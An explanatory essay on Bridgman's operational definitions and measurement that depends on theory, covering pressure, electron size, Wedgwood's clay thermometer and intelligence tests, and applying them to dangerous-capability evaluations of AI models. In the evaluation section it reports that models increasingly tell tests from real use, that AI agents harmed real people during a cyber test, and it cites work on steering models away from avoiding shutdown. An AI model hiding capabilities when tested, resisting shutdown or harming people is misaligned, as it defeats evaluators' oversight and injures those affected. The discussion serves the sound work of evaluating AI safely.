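# Bridgman's operational definitions and the testing of dangerous AI capabilities

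## Operational definitions and dangerous-capability tests

An operational definition defines a concept by the procedure that measures or detects it. Geologists, for example, define the hardness of a mineral by which other minerals will scratch it. The procedure is an operation, whether people carry it out in a laboratory or on paper. Percy Bridgman (1882–1961), a physicist at Harvard, proposed in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations that measure it, which is the strict form of operationalism. Under a moderate form, scientists need only tie every concept to some measuring operation, and the concept can mean more than the operation.

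Testing artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous capabilities raises a related question. Companies and governments want to know whether a new AI model (a trained program, such as those behind chatbots) could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, so they test the model before any harm occurs and act on the result. A capability, in this setting, is what a model can do, as distinct from what it did on one occasion or tends to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Once the testers have a score, they must decide whether the test defines what "capability" means, or whether inferring the capability from the score requires assumptions that the test does not check.

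### Bridgman's thesis

Bridgman met the problem of measurement in his own laboratory. He invented a leakproof seal for pressure vessels, in which the internal pressure tightened the packing. After that, as Kemble and Birch (1970) explain in *Percy Williams Bridgman*, only the strength of the metal limited the pressures he could reach. By 1910 he was reporting pressures of 20,000 kilograms per square centimetre and more, or roughly 20,000 atmospheres, and he eventually reached 100,000. Existing gauges broke down at such pressures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman had to establish new measures as he kept breaking his own records, and had good reason to wonder what a pressure is when nobody can measure it.

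Bridgman's basic instrument was the free-piston gauge. Fluid pushes against a small piston, a known weight holds the piston in place, and the weight divided by the piston's area gives the pressure. The version he described in 1911 worked up to 13,000 kilograms per square centimetre, well short of what his apparatus could produce. For routine work he used a coil of manganin, an alloy whose electrical resistance changes with pressure. An earlier experimenter had found that this change is linear up to 4,200 atmospheres. Kemble and Birch describe how Bridgman compared the coil with the piston gauge and showed that the relation stays linear to at least 12,000. Above the piston gauge's range, reading a pressure off the coil requires assuming that the relation is still linear. Such an assumption is an auxiliary premise, meaning one that the measurement does not test but that is needed to infer the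 quantity from the reading.

The other influence on Bridgman was Einstein's special theory of relativity, which he first had to teach in 1914. Physicists before Einstein had assumed that whether two events were simultaneous depended only on the events. To judge whether events in different places were simultaneous, Einstein proposed sending a light beam from each event to the midpoint between them and checking whether the beams arrive together. Observers in relative motion can get different answers, so simultaneity also depends on the observer. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman argued that physicists could have allowed for this discovery decades earlier if they had paid attention to what they do when they judge two events simultaneous. He admitted that Einstein had never stated the lesson in this form.

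Bridgman held that, in general, "the concept is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". These operations are physical for physical concepts and mental for mathematical ones. On this view, a concept without any operation has no meaning. Newton's absolute time, which flows evenly without regard to anything external, is therefore meaningless in physics, whereas a more cautious critic might have called it non-existent.

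Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house lot with a rod, a person lays the rod along the edge, marks where it ends, moves it up to the mark, and counts the repetitions. Even this requires precautions about the rod's temperature and any magnetic forces on it. To measure a large piece of land, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from both ends of it, and calculates the remaining distances from the angles. Because the lines of sight are beams of light, the calculation assumes that light travels straight and that Euclid's geometry holds for it. Bridgman pointed out that surveyors can check this only in part. The mathematician Gauss had confirmed that the angles of one large triangle on the ground add up to 180 degrees, within the error of his instruments. No one can check the distances to stars against a rod.

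Bridgman concluded that two sets of operations define two concepts, and that strictly each should have its own name. Length measured with a rod and length measured with light are therefore different concepts. He allowed scientists to use one name where both procedures apply and their results agree within experimental error, but he regarded this as a convenience, because the results might not agree elsewhere. He illustrated this with a moving streetcar. One can measure its length by climbing aboard with a metre stick, or, following Einstein, by having observers on the ground note where its two ends are at the same instant and then measuring between those points. The two methods agree when the streetcar is at rest. At high speed the second gives a shorter length, while the first, as far as anyone had been able to tell, gives the same length as before.

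Bridgman's caution has held up better than his claim about meaning. He calibrated his coil at the pressure at which mercury melts at 0°C, which he put at 7,640 kilograms per square centimetre, and this figure entered every compressibility measurement he made with the coil. In 1963 other physicists, using much more elaborate apparatus, obtained 7,715.6. Kemble and Birch call the difference an error of possibly 1 percent, as any physicist would. On the strict view, however, it is hard to say what Bridgman got wrong, because each procedure defines its own concept and each number would be correct for that concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Donald Gillies made the general point that if the method defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it measures what it should.

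In 1938 Bridgman conceded that his statement about synonymy was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Others attacked his rule about names, including the philosopher Carl Hempel, who objected that it would produce an endless supply of lengths and temperatures, when science aims at a simple and unified account of nature. Bridgman answered that two procedures may well measure the same aspect of the world, but that no one was entitled to assume this without showing it. This requirement does not depend on his theory of meaning, so it still holds if that theory is abandoned. He also recognized a difficulty with it: many measurements rely on the theories that physicists want to test with them.

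### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, described its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). An evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. For example, a threat model might concern a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. If experts judge that such novices usually fail because they lack practical laboratory skill, that skill is a bottleneck, and an AI model that supplied it would remove an obstacle to a great deal of harm.

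The developer also sets a threshold, a level of capability at which it will require added safeguards. A law can also set a threshold and attach duties to it. Developers usually write thresholds in words. A typical one is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in creating and deploying biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Significant help" can't be measured directly, so someone has to choose tasks to stand for it.

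The easiest test to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred biology questions. If a new model consistently scores below an older one that the developer has already judged safe, the developer may stop testing. Otherwise, the developer can test the bottleneck directly, for instance by asking the model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. The most demanding option is to simulate a large part of the threat. Novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success measures the model's uplift, the improvement it gives people over the tools they already have.

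How well a model does on any of these tasks depends on elicitation: the prompts, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to get its best performance. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and test scores can make a refusal look like a lack of knowledge. Some developers therefore keep a version only for testing, with most of the refusals trained away, since an attacker might manage the same. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match their effort to what the people in the threat model could realistically achieve. It also warns that a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with later ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

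A score means little until testers compare it with something, often the performance of human experts. If a novice with the model does far worse than a specialist with a doctorate, the developer may conclude that the bottleneck remains. Concluding that a model lacks a capability is called a rule-out. This rule-out depends on an auxiliary premise, which the Frontier Model Forum states openly, that risk becomes unacceptable only as performance approaches expert level. It also assumes that experts picked the right bottleneck, because a model that fails at inventing new biological threats might still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested.

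Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model as it is, add safeguards, or run a more demanding test. The evidence often supports only a cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models could give such help.

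Developers run most of these evaluations on their own models. By April 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published frameworks linking tests to decisions, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. Public bodies also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute draws on three years of this work in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It had to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations in 2026 after AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) took action against real people during a test. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation activity, according to its announcement, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

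The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, tests models before release if the developer agrees. A blog post, *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026), lists agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and, from May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The think tank Third Way objects in *Check Before Launch* that developers can withdraw at any time and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing.

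### Three claims about a score

People who use these tests make different claims about what a score is, sometimes without separating them.

One claim is that a model's test score is the capability. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), a paper on how easily people can steer language models toward or away from behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, comes close to this view. It defines capability as "what the AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol", and treats it as something researchers can observe and measure with benchmarks. The motive is much like Bridgman's, because a stated protocol avoids the assumptions from biology that come with words such as "intelligence". The definition also shares a drawback with Bridgman's. If the protocol is part of the definition, a new prompt or a new tool creates a new capability, and the test cannot mismeasure the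 old one.

Another view is that the score is evidence of the capability. *ECBD* (2024), a proposal for designing benchmarks, treats a capability as a construct, an attribute that people infer from test results rather than observe directly. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that evaluators should state their assumptions about capability openly and treat evaluation as inference under uncertainty. On this view, a capability is much like a disposition, a property defined by what would happen under given conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a model may be able to do something that no tester has yet got it to do. Tests can therefore mislead, and evaluators need to argue that theirs do not. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of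 the named construct. Evaluators often fail to make the argument for it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers seldom examine the validity of benchmarks closely enough, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that people often take benchmark results as evidence of capabilities broader than the ones tested.

The remaining claim is that the score is an agreed trigger for action, whatever the capability may be. A speed limit works this way, since a police officer can stop a speeding driver without showing that the driver was dangerous. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, sets up a trigger for AI models that are good at hacking. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director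 of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify. Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners.

This kind of trigger can work without a theory of capability, but it needs a procedure that people can identify. In *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Rozen (2026) reported that an official said in August 2026 that the tests were final but did not immediately disclose the metrics. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers as one of the unanswered questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside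 to catch a mistake. A mistake is possible only if the score is more than a trigger. The order describes the benchmarks as a way to assess advanced cyber capabilities, so its threshold makes sense only if the scores are also evidence of those capabilities.

The three claims lead to different conclusions when two tests disagree. Suppose a model refuses most of the questions on a biology test and scores 20 percent, then scores 80 percent after its developer trains the refusals away. Someone who holds that the score is the capability would count two capabilities, one for each protocol, and see no discrepancy to explain. Someone who treats scores as evidence would say that the 20 percent mostly reflected the refusals and was a poor guide to what the model could do. If the score is an agreed trigger, the outcome depends on which version of the model the rule specifies for testing. If it specifies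 the version with refusals and the threshold is 50 percent, the developer doesn't have to add further safeguards, even if an attacker could remove the refusals in an afternoon.

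## Electron size and furnace heat: measurements that depend on a theory

Using a reading as evidence of something else requires a reason to connect the two. In physics the reason is usually a law, such as the law that mercury expands as it warms. The law is then an auxiliary premise, and scientists sometimes have to use it where they cannot check it. Bridgman discussed one such case in 1927, the diameter of the electron. An older case is Josiah Wedgwood's attempt in the 1780s to measure the heat of a pottery furnace.

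### The diameter of an electron

Physicists of Bridgman's time put the diameter of an electron at about 10⁻¹³ centimetres. Nobody could measure an electron with a ruler, so Bridgman asked what the statement could mean. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered that one has to look at how physicists got the number. They had taken the field equations of electrodynamics, which relate electric and magnetic forces to positions in space, derived further equations from them, put in experimental data, and solved for the diameter.

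A simple version of the calculation shows where the theory enters. Suppose that the electron's charge, e, sits on the surface of a sphere of diameter d. In the units that physicists then used, the field equations give the electric field around the sphere an energy of e²/d. Suppose also that this energy accounts for the electron's entire mass, m. Einstein's relation between mass and energy then gives e²/d = mc², where c is the speed of light, and therefore

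d = e²/mc².

Experiments supply the three quantities on the right, and the result is 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ centimetres. No step involves measuring a length in the ordinary sense. The calculation also requires the field equations to hold at distances far smaller than any at which physicists had verified them, and Bridgman regarded their validity there as one of the most doubtful questions in the physics of his day.

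To settle that question, a physicist would have to compare the forces near an electron with the forces that the equations predict at each distance. This requires measuring distances of around 10⁻¹³ centimetres, which could only be calculated from the equations themselves. Putting the calculated d back into e²/d = mc² doesn't test the equations, because the two sides will agree whatever the electron is like. Bridgman called this a vicious circle. He argued that if length at that scale has no meaning apart from the equations, then neither does the question of whether they are correct there.

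Bridgman did not object to every length that depends on a theory. Physicists also calculated the distance between neighbouring planes of atoms in a crystal, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres, using X-ray data and the wave theory of light. They could check this result. They worked out the weight of one atom from the crystal's spacing and density. They then used this weight and the spacing in a different crystal of the same atoms to predict the second crystal's density, and compared the prediction with a direct measurement. Such checks succeeded with fairly high accuracy, and Bridgman said they greatly restored his confidence. He knew of no comparable check for the electron.

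Bridgman found the same circularity in measuring very short times. *Notes to Operationalism* (Chang, 2019) cites his example of an electron that hits an atom and comes to rest in 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. No clock can time this, so the figure has meaning only through the equations of electrodynamics, which physicists can test only by measuring times and distances.

Bridgman's doubts about the electron were justified. Later collision experiments found no sign that the electron has any size, down to distances at least a thousand times smaller than 10⁻¹³ centimetres, and physicists now treat it as a point. They still use the quantity e²/mc² and call it the "classical electron radius", but they no longer take it for the electron's size.

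### Whether an atom is a clock

Bridgman raised a related problem about testing general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The theory predicts that clocks run slow near a heavy body such as the sun. Atoms give off light at fixed frequencies, so if an atom is a clock, light from atoms in the sun should have a slightly lower frequency than light from the same atoms on earth. Astronomers would see it shifted toward the red.

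If they find the shift, Bridgman asked, have they proved general relativity, proved that the atom is a clock, or merely found some connection between the atom and the rest of nature? The prediction depends on both the theory and the premise that atoms are clocks. Not finding the shift would be just as ambiguous, because a critic could blame the theory while a supporter blamed the premise. Ordinary clocks raise the same difficulty. Physicists use clocks to establish the laws of motion, and they trust a clock because those laws imply that its mechanism runs regularly.

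In 1967 an international conference settled part of the question by defining the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a caesium atom. Since then, a caesium atom has been a clock by definition. Physicists still had to find out by experiment whether other kinds of atom keep the same time as caesium, and whether gravity slows them all as Einstein's theory requires.

### Wedgwood's clay thermometer

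The English potter Wedgwood needed to know how hot his kilns were. Ordinary thermometers were useless because mercury boils well below a kiln's working temperature, and he complained that descriptions such as "bright red" and "white heat" were too vague to reproduce a result. In *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees* (1782), he proposed using clay as the thermometer. Clay shrinks in the fire and stays shrunk when it cools, so a potter can measure it afterwards.

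Wedgwood made clay pieces half an inch wide. After firing a piece, he slid it between two brass rulers until it stuck. The gap between the rulers narrowed from half an inch to three-tenths of an inch over their length of 24 inches. He marked them in tenths of an inch, which gave 240 degrees, so each degree meant a shrinkage of 1/600 of the original width. The scale started at a red heat visible in daylight. The hottest fire he had produced reached 160 degrees, at which the clay had lost more than a quarter of its width.

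Up to this point Wedgwood had done what Bridgman would later recommend. He had measured a new range of heat with a new procedure and a new unit, and he had claimed no connection with other thermometers. But he wanted readers to understand his degrees in familiar terms, so in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784) he converted them to Fahrenheit.

For this he used silver, which expands both at heats that a mercury thermometer can measure and at heats that shrink clay. He placed a small piece of silver in a tapering gauge and recorded how far it slid. Between 50°F and the boiling point of mercury, which he put at 600°F, the silver's expansion took up 27.5 divisions of the gauge, or 20°F per division. A trial with boiling water had given almost the same value, 20.25°F.

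He then heated the silver and several clay pieces together in a large oven. In one firing the clay read 2¼ degrees and the silver 66 divisions. At 20°F a division, counted from 50°F, that made 1,370°F. In a hotter firing the clay read 6¼ degrees and the silver 92 divisions, which made 1,890°F. Four degrees of clay thus corresponded to 520°F, or 130°F each, and the zero of the clay scale fell at 1,077.5°F. For a clay reading of W degrees, the conversion was

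°F = 1,077.5 + 130 × W.

His small air furnace, at 160 degrees, came out at 21,877°F. The surface of the sun is at about 10,000°F.

Wedgwood had compared the clay with the silver over only four degrees, and he extended the result over another 154. He was assuming that clay shrinks by the same amount for every equal rise in temperature. He had written in 1782 that the shrinkage "proceeds regularly, as the heat increases", but his two firings could not show this, because a straight line fits any two points. He also assumed that silver keeps expanding at the same rate far above the boiling point of mercury. This probably misled him even within the range he had compared, since his silver was still solid at what he took to be 1,890°F, and silver melts at 1,763°F by current measurements.

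Wedgwood did look for an independent check. The French scientists Lavoisier and Laplace had recently shown how to measure the heat in an object by the amount of ice it melts, and he tried the method on his clay pieces. The ice soaked up some of the meltwater, and some refroze, so he gave up.

### Daniell's objections

The chemist John Frederic Daniell rejected Wedgwood's temperatures in 1821. He had built an instrument in which a platinum bar expanded inside an earthenware tube and turned a pointer, and it gave far lower figures. He also gave an argument that did not depend on his instrument. Anyone who has worked with silver crucibles, he wrote, knows how soon silver melts once it is bright red. Wedgwood had put red heat visible in daylight at 1,077°F and the melting point of silver at 4,717°F. If those numbers were right, a red-hot silver crucible would have to get another 3,640°F hotter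 before it melted, but the extra fuel and draught the furnace needed to melt it were far too small for such a rise.

Daniell made a similar point about iron. Blacksmiths weld iron when its surface is starting to melt. Wedgwood put the lowest welding heat at 12,777°F and the melting point of cast iron at 17,977°F, and Daniell could not believe that the two were more than 5,000 degrees apart.

Daniell also complained that it was hard to get clay pieces of uniform composition, and that a long spell at a lower heat could shrink them as much as a short spell at a higher one. Wedgwood had said that his own experiments ruled this out. If Daniell was right, a reading of 90 degrees did not correspond to a single temperature, so even a curved scale would not have corrected the instrument.

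The French chemist Guyton de Morveau tried to keep Wedgwood's scale by correcting the value of a degree. In *On a New Register-Pyrometer, for Measuring the Expansions of Solids* (1830), Daniell explains why the correction failed. Guyton compared the clay with a platinum instrument at fairly low heats, lowered the value of a degree from 130°F to 62.5°F, and moved the zero down to 517°F. The zero was supposed to be a red heat visible in daylight, but 517°F is below the boiling point of mercury, and boiling mercury does not glow. At the other end of the scale, Guyton's correction still put iron's melting point above 8,600°F. Daniell calculated that a degree would have to be worth only about 20°F to give iron a sensible melting point. If clay shrank evenly, a degree would have had the same value throughout the scale.

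NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of the same name, lists the historical melting points beside current ones, in degrees Fahrenheit.

| Metal | Wedgwood | Daniell | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 4,717 | 2,233 | 1,763 |
| Copper | 4,587 | 2,548 | 1,984 |
| Gold | 5,237 | 2,590 | 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 17,977 | 3,479 | 2,100–2,190 |

Daniell came much closer, although his figure for cast iron is roughly 1,300 degrees too high. He had checked his platinum bar against a mercury thermometer only up to mercury's boiling point, and beyond that he too extrapolated in a straight line.

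### The circle between law and measurement

The electron and the furnace present the same problem. A scientist wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only a reading Y, such as the width of a piece of clay. To infer X from Y, she needs a law that links them. To test the law, she has to compare values of Y with values of X, so she needs to know X already. She could get X from a different instrument, but that instrument relies on a law of its own. As the philosopher Schlesinger (1967) observed in an encyclopedia article on operationalism, a mercury thermometer relies on the way mercury expands with temperature. A platinum-wire thermometer relies on the way electrical resistance changes with temperature. Even a measuring rod is useful only if it keeps its length when it is moved, and checking that requires another rod.

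One way to avoid this problem is to turn the law into a definition. Wedgwood could have declared that above red heat, "temperature" means whatever the clay's shrinkage indicates. The clay would then shrink evenly with temperature by definition, and no evidence could contradict it. Strict operationalism allows this, and most of its critics have objected to the consequences.

Gillies's objection, that a method cannot be invalid if it defines the concept, is clearest in measurements of extreme cold. Between 1733 and 1743 Johann Gmelin travelled in Siberia with a mercury thermometer and recorded a temperature of −120°F. The mercury had frozen, but he trusted the reading because he believed that a thermometer, unlike the senses, could not err. According to NYU, Thomas Hutchins, working at Fort Albany in 1781–82, found that mercury freezes at about −40°F. In 1837 the physicist Claude Pouillet got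 nearly the same result with an electrical thermometer, and six alcohol thermometers agreed with it to within half a degree Celsius. If the mercury thermometer had defined temperature, Gmelin's −120°F would have been correct, and these later experiments would have been about some other quantity. L. J. Russell made a similar objection in 1928, a year after Bridgman's book appeared. He argued that when scientists call some measuring procedures better than others, they can only mean better at measuring something that exists apart from the procedures.

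A strict operationalist could reply that mercury temperature and alcohol temperature are two concepts. The physicist R. B. Lindsay objected in 1937 that this would defeat the purpose of physics, which is to describe experience with as few concepts as possible. *Operationism again*, a more recent criticism of Bridgman's defenders, goes further. It argues that if each operation defines its own concept, then a person who uses the same ruler at two different times has measured two different things, and it makes no sense to speak of repeating a measurement. Hempel, who shared Lindsay's worry about endless concepts, added that scientists often have to change a measuring procedure as their theories improve. After Hutchins, for example, they had good reason to stop using mercury below −40°F, and they could justify the change because their concept of temperature did not depend on mercury.

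In 1949 Bridgman accused Einstein of forgetting his own lesson. Einstein had defined simultaneity in special relativity by a procedure with light beams, but his general relativity used ideas, such as the curvature of space-time, that Bridgman thought too far removed from anything physicists could do. Einstein replied that a physical theory does not need a separate operational test for each of its assertions. On this view, the vicious circle matters less than Bridgman thought, because physicists can test the theory as a whole through the predictions they can check, and accept the rest along with it.

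Bridgman had conceded much of this. He accepted that nobody can directly measure the stress inside a solid body, and in 1953 he said that theorists were free to explore any construction they liked, provided it connected with operations somewhere. Lindsay remarked that this was Einstein's position. But Einstein's reply does not remove Bridgman's reason to worry about the electron. Physicists can test an equation that relates three quantities only if they can measure all three independently. If they must calculate one of them from the equation itself, no result can contradict the equation. A theory can survive a few such cases, but each one reduces how much of the theory an experiment could contradict.

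### Heating and melting as checks on a thermometer

Lindsay and Gillies thought that only a theory could show whether two procedures measure the same thing. Chang, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, disagrees. He asks why Wedgwood and everyone else wanted to convert the clay scale to Fahrenheit when it already worked well enough for comparing one firing with another. They had no agreed theory of temperature to show that a furnace and a warm room differ in the same property, but they felt sure of it, and Chang thinks they had good reason.

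His explanation is that many of the things people do with hot objects are not measurements. A potter brings clay to furnace heat by burning fuel, just as people do to warm a room, and he burns more fuel for longer to make the clay hotter. When he takes the clay out, it cools through every lower temperature until he can hold it. A founder can melt iron without knowing its precise melting point. These activities connect furnace temperatures with ordinary ones even though no thermometer covers both. They also come with rough expectations: fire makes things hotter, two objects in contact move toward the same temperature, and a steady fire heats a crucible steadily up to some maximum, unless the contents are melting or boiling.

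According to Chang, such expectations can show that a measure is wrong before anyone has a good measure or a finished theory. His main example is Daniell's argument about silver crucibles. Wedgwood had reasoned in a similar way in 1782, when he considered measuring heat by the weight that clay loses in the fire. He dropped the idea because the clay lost only about two per cent of its weight between a low red heat and the heat that melts copper, which seemed far too little for so large a difference. He had no thermometer for either heat and relied on what he knew from working with kilns.

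Chang therefore sets two requirements for extending a measure into a new range. The new measure must agree with the old one where both work, and it must fit what people already know about the new range. Wedgwood's conversion met the first requirement fairly well, since he had joined the clay to the silver and the silver to the mercury, but it failed the second badly. A scientist who follows both requirements ends up with one concept of temperature that covers a wider range, rather than the scattered concepts Hempel feared. Chang regards this as the best use of Bridgman's caution, because the scientist has to point to actual operations at each step instead of assuming that a word keeps its meaning.

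Chang may have escaped only from finished theory, not from theory altogether. The claim that more fuel means a higher temperature is a crude law with exceptions. A pan of melting ice, for example, takes in heat for a long time without getting any warmer. Chang allows for changes of state, but people had to learn that exception, and someone who didn't know about it would draw false conclusions from the amount of fuel burned. Daniell's argument depends on the premise that nothing similar happens on a large scale between red heat and the melting of silver, which his crucibles could not establish by themselves. On the definition used here, his rough knowledge consists of auxiliary premises, and Wedgwood's straight line was one too.

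Wedgwood's line rested on an assumption he could not check, about how clay behaves at temperatures nobody could measure. Daniell's premises, by contrast, came from generations of people heating things for other purposes, and did not depend on the clay scale or his platinum bar. They could also be quite inaccurate without undermining his conclusion, because Wedgwood was wrong by so much. Chang is right, then, that one can break the circle without a finished theory, but doing so still requires some independent causal knowledge.

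Such knowledge is also coarse, so it can reveal only large errors. It was enough to rule out 17,977°F for the melting point of cast iron, but not Daniell's 3,479°F. For finer corrections scientists had to compare instruments, and NYU quotes Chang's judgement that the methods Wedgwood's critics preferred were no better founded than his. Their main advantage was that they agreed with one another. Daniell was pleased to learn that two French chemists, Clément and Desormes, had used melted ice to estimate the melting point of cast iron and got 3,164°F. But their method assumes that warming iron by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. It actually takes more as the iron gets hotter, which makes the estimate too high. The two quite different methods agreed fairly well, but both results were about a thousand degrees or more above the true figure.

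Chang's approach helps much less with the electron. People had been heating and melting things for thousands of years before anyone measured a furnace's heat, but nobody had everyday experience with single electrons that could have exposed an absurd diameter. Physicists eventually got independent evidence from high-energy particle collisions, but interpreting them required quantum theory, which was still taking shape when Bridgman wrote.

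## Intelligence tests: from operational definition to construct validity

Psychologists who set out to measure intelligence had some everyday knowledge to start from, as potters did with heat, because teachers and employers already judged some people brighter than others. But these judgements were vague and often conflicted, and a psychologist who doubted a test score had nothing as reliable as a melting crucible to check it against.

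The problem became public after the First World War, when United States Army psychologists reported that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that an intelligence test resembles a ruler only in that both give numbers. He wrote that people know how to isolate length, whether in soldiers or bricks, but not intelligence.

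### What the tests test

In 1923, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring defended the tests in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* by claiming less for them. "Intelligence is what the tests test," he wrote. He admitted that this definition was narrow, but offered it as a starting point that later observations could extend. It also made the army's finding less alarming. On this definition, a mental age of fourteen means only that people's scores stop rising at about that age. Adults go on gaining knowledge and skill, and the army had competent surgeons who scored low.

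Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* calls Boring's view "proto-operationism" because it came four years before Bridgman's book. But Boring went beyond his own definition almost at once. Intelligence tests of the time were batteries of smaller tests, such as tests of arithmetic or verbal relations. Boring noted that two whole batteries agreed with each other better than the smaller tests inside them did. He thought this was because each smaller test measures some special ability along with a "common factor", and adding up many of them cancels out the special abilities. He took the common factor to be intelligence, which no test measured in pure form. A strict operationalist could not say this, because under strict operationalism each battery would define its own intelligence.

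Boring's student Stanley Smith Stevens turned the idea into a programme in two 1935 articles. He urged psychologists to define every concept by public, repeatable operations, and promised "the revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions". He argued that psychologists could study even experience scientifically if they equated it with telling things apart. To study loudness, for instance, they could record which of two tones a listener picks as louder. Verhaegh quotes a psychologist who remembered that within a few years nearly everyone in the field was some kind of operationist.

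### Hunger, and Bridgman's quarrel with the psychologists

Operationists disagreed about what to do with ordinary words for mental states. B. F. Skinner, another Harvard psychologist, preferred to do without them. In 1930 he showed that the amount of food N that a deprived rat eats in time t follows the equation

N = Ktⁿ,

where K is a constant and n stays between 0.67 and 0.71, even with different rats and different sizes of food. He could predict how the rat would eat without mentioning hunger.

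Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, kept the word "hunger" and measured it by the time since an animal's last feeding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment. *Operationism again* argues that Tolman reversed the purpose of operationism by using operations to make concepts such as desire and purpose respectable, when Bridgman had used them to get rid of suspect concepts. Hours without food were a sign of hunger, so they could mislead an experimenter about how hungry an animal was.

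Psychology teachers passed on Tolman's version under Bridgman's name. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) describes the standard lesson, in which nobody can measure anger directly, so a researcher measures loudness of voice or blood pressure and calls that the operational definition of anger. But if raised blood pressure defined anger, anyone whose blood pressure rose from running upstairs would count as angry.

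Bridgman wanted little to do with the movement. In 1936, after discussions with Stevens, he wrote privately, "I have rather washed my hands of him," and by 1953 he felt that he had "created a Frankenstein". Stevens valued operations because anyone could watch and repeat them, which kept private experience out of psychology. Bridgman held that operations are themselves private, because a scientist has to keep checking that he is doing what he means to do. In a 1939 talk he called this checking "as private as my toothache". He saw no reason to treat another person's report of a measurement as equal to a measurement of his own. He could rely on his own measurements because he built most of his instruments and did most of his laboratory work himself. Psychologists who tested thousands of recruits could not work this way, so they needed measures that strangers could use and check.

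### Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the committee's main new idea, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). The paper begins with cases that do not need construct validity. An employer who gives applicants a puzzle with blocks can later compare their scores with how well they do the job. If the scores predict job performance, the employer need not ask what the puzzle measures.

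Many attributes have no such criterion. A psychologist might check a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learn that the psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he straightened a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better evidence of rigidity than the test. Tolman's measure of hunger has a similar weakness. If two rats have gone twelve hours without food and one spent the night running in a wheel, they are equally hungry by that measure, but a researcher interested in the body's need for food would expect the runner to be hungrier.

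Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They called a connected set of such laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. These laws relate observations to one another, constructs to observations, and constructs to one another. At least some of the laws must involve observations for the network to predict anything.

This changes the rule for deciding when two procedures measure the same thing. Bridgman wanted their results to agree wherever both could be used. Cronbach and Meehl accepted a proof from within the network of laws, and pointed out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room although no single procedure measures both. Physicists can rely on a well-tested theory, but Cronbach and Meehl admitted that the laws in psychology are crude and half explicit, and that psychologists will know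 exactly what anxiety is only when they know all the laws about it.

Their main example is an imaginary test, X, that is supposed to measure how prone people are to anxiety. A small network for this construct might contain three laws:

- Anxiety-prone people sweat more at the palms under threat, whether the threat is to their grades or to their money.
- People who know them well find them tense.
- Proneness to anxiety has little to do with academic ambition.

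X correlates 0.50 with how much students sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation between two sets of scores, and 1 means a perfect one.) This is consistent with X measuring anxiety, but also with it measuring ambition, since ambitious students would be upset to fail. Further results favour anxiety. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Psychiatric patients with anxiety score highest on X, followed by patients with depression and then ordinary people. X is also almost unrelated to social class and career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

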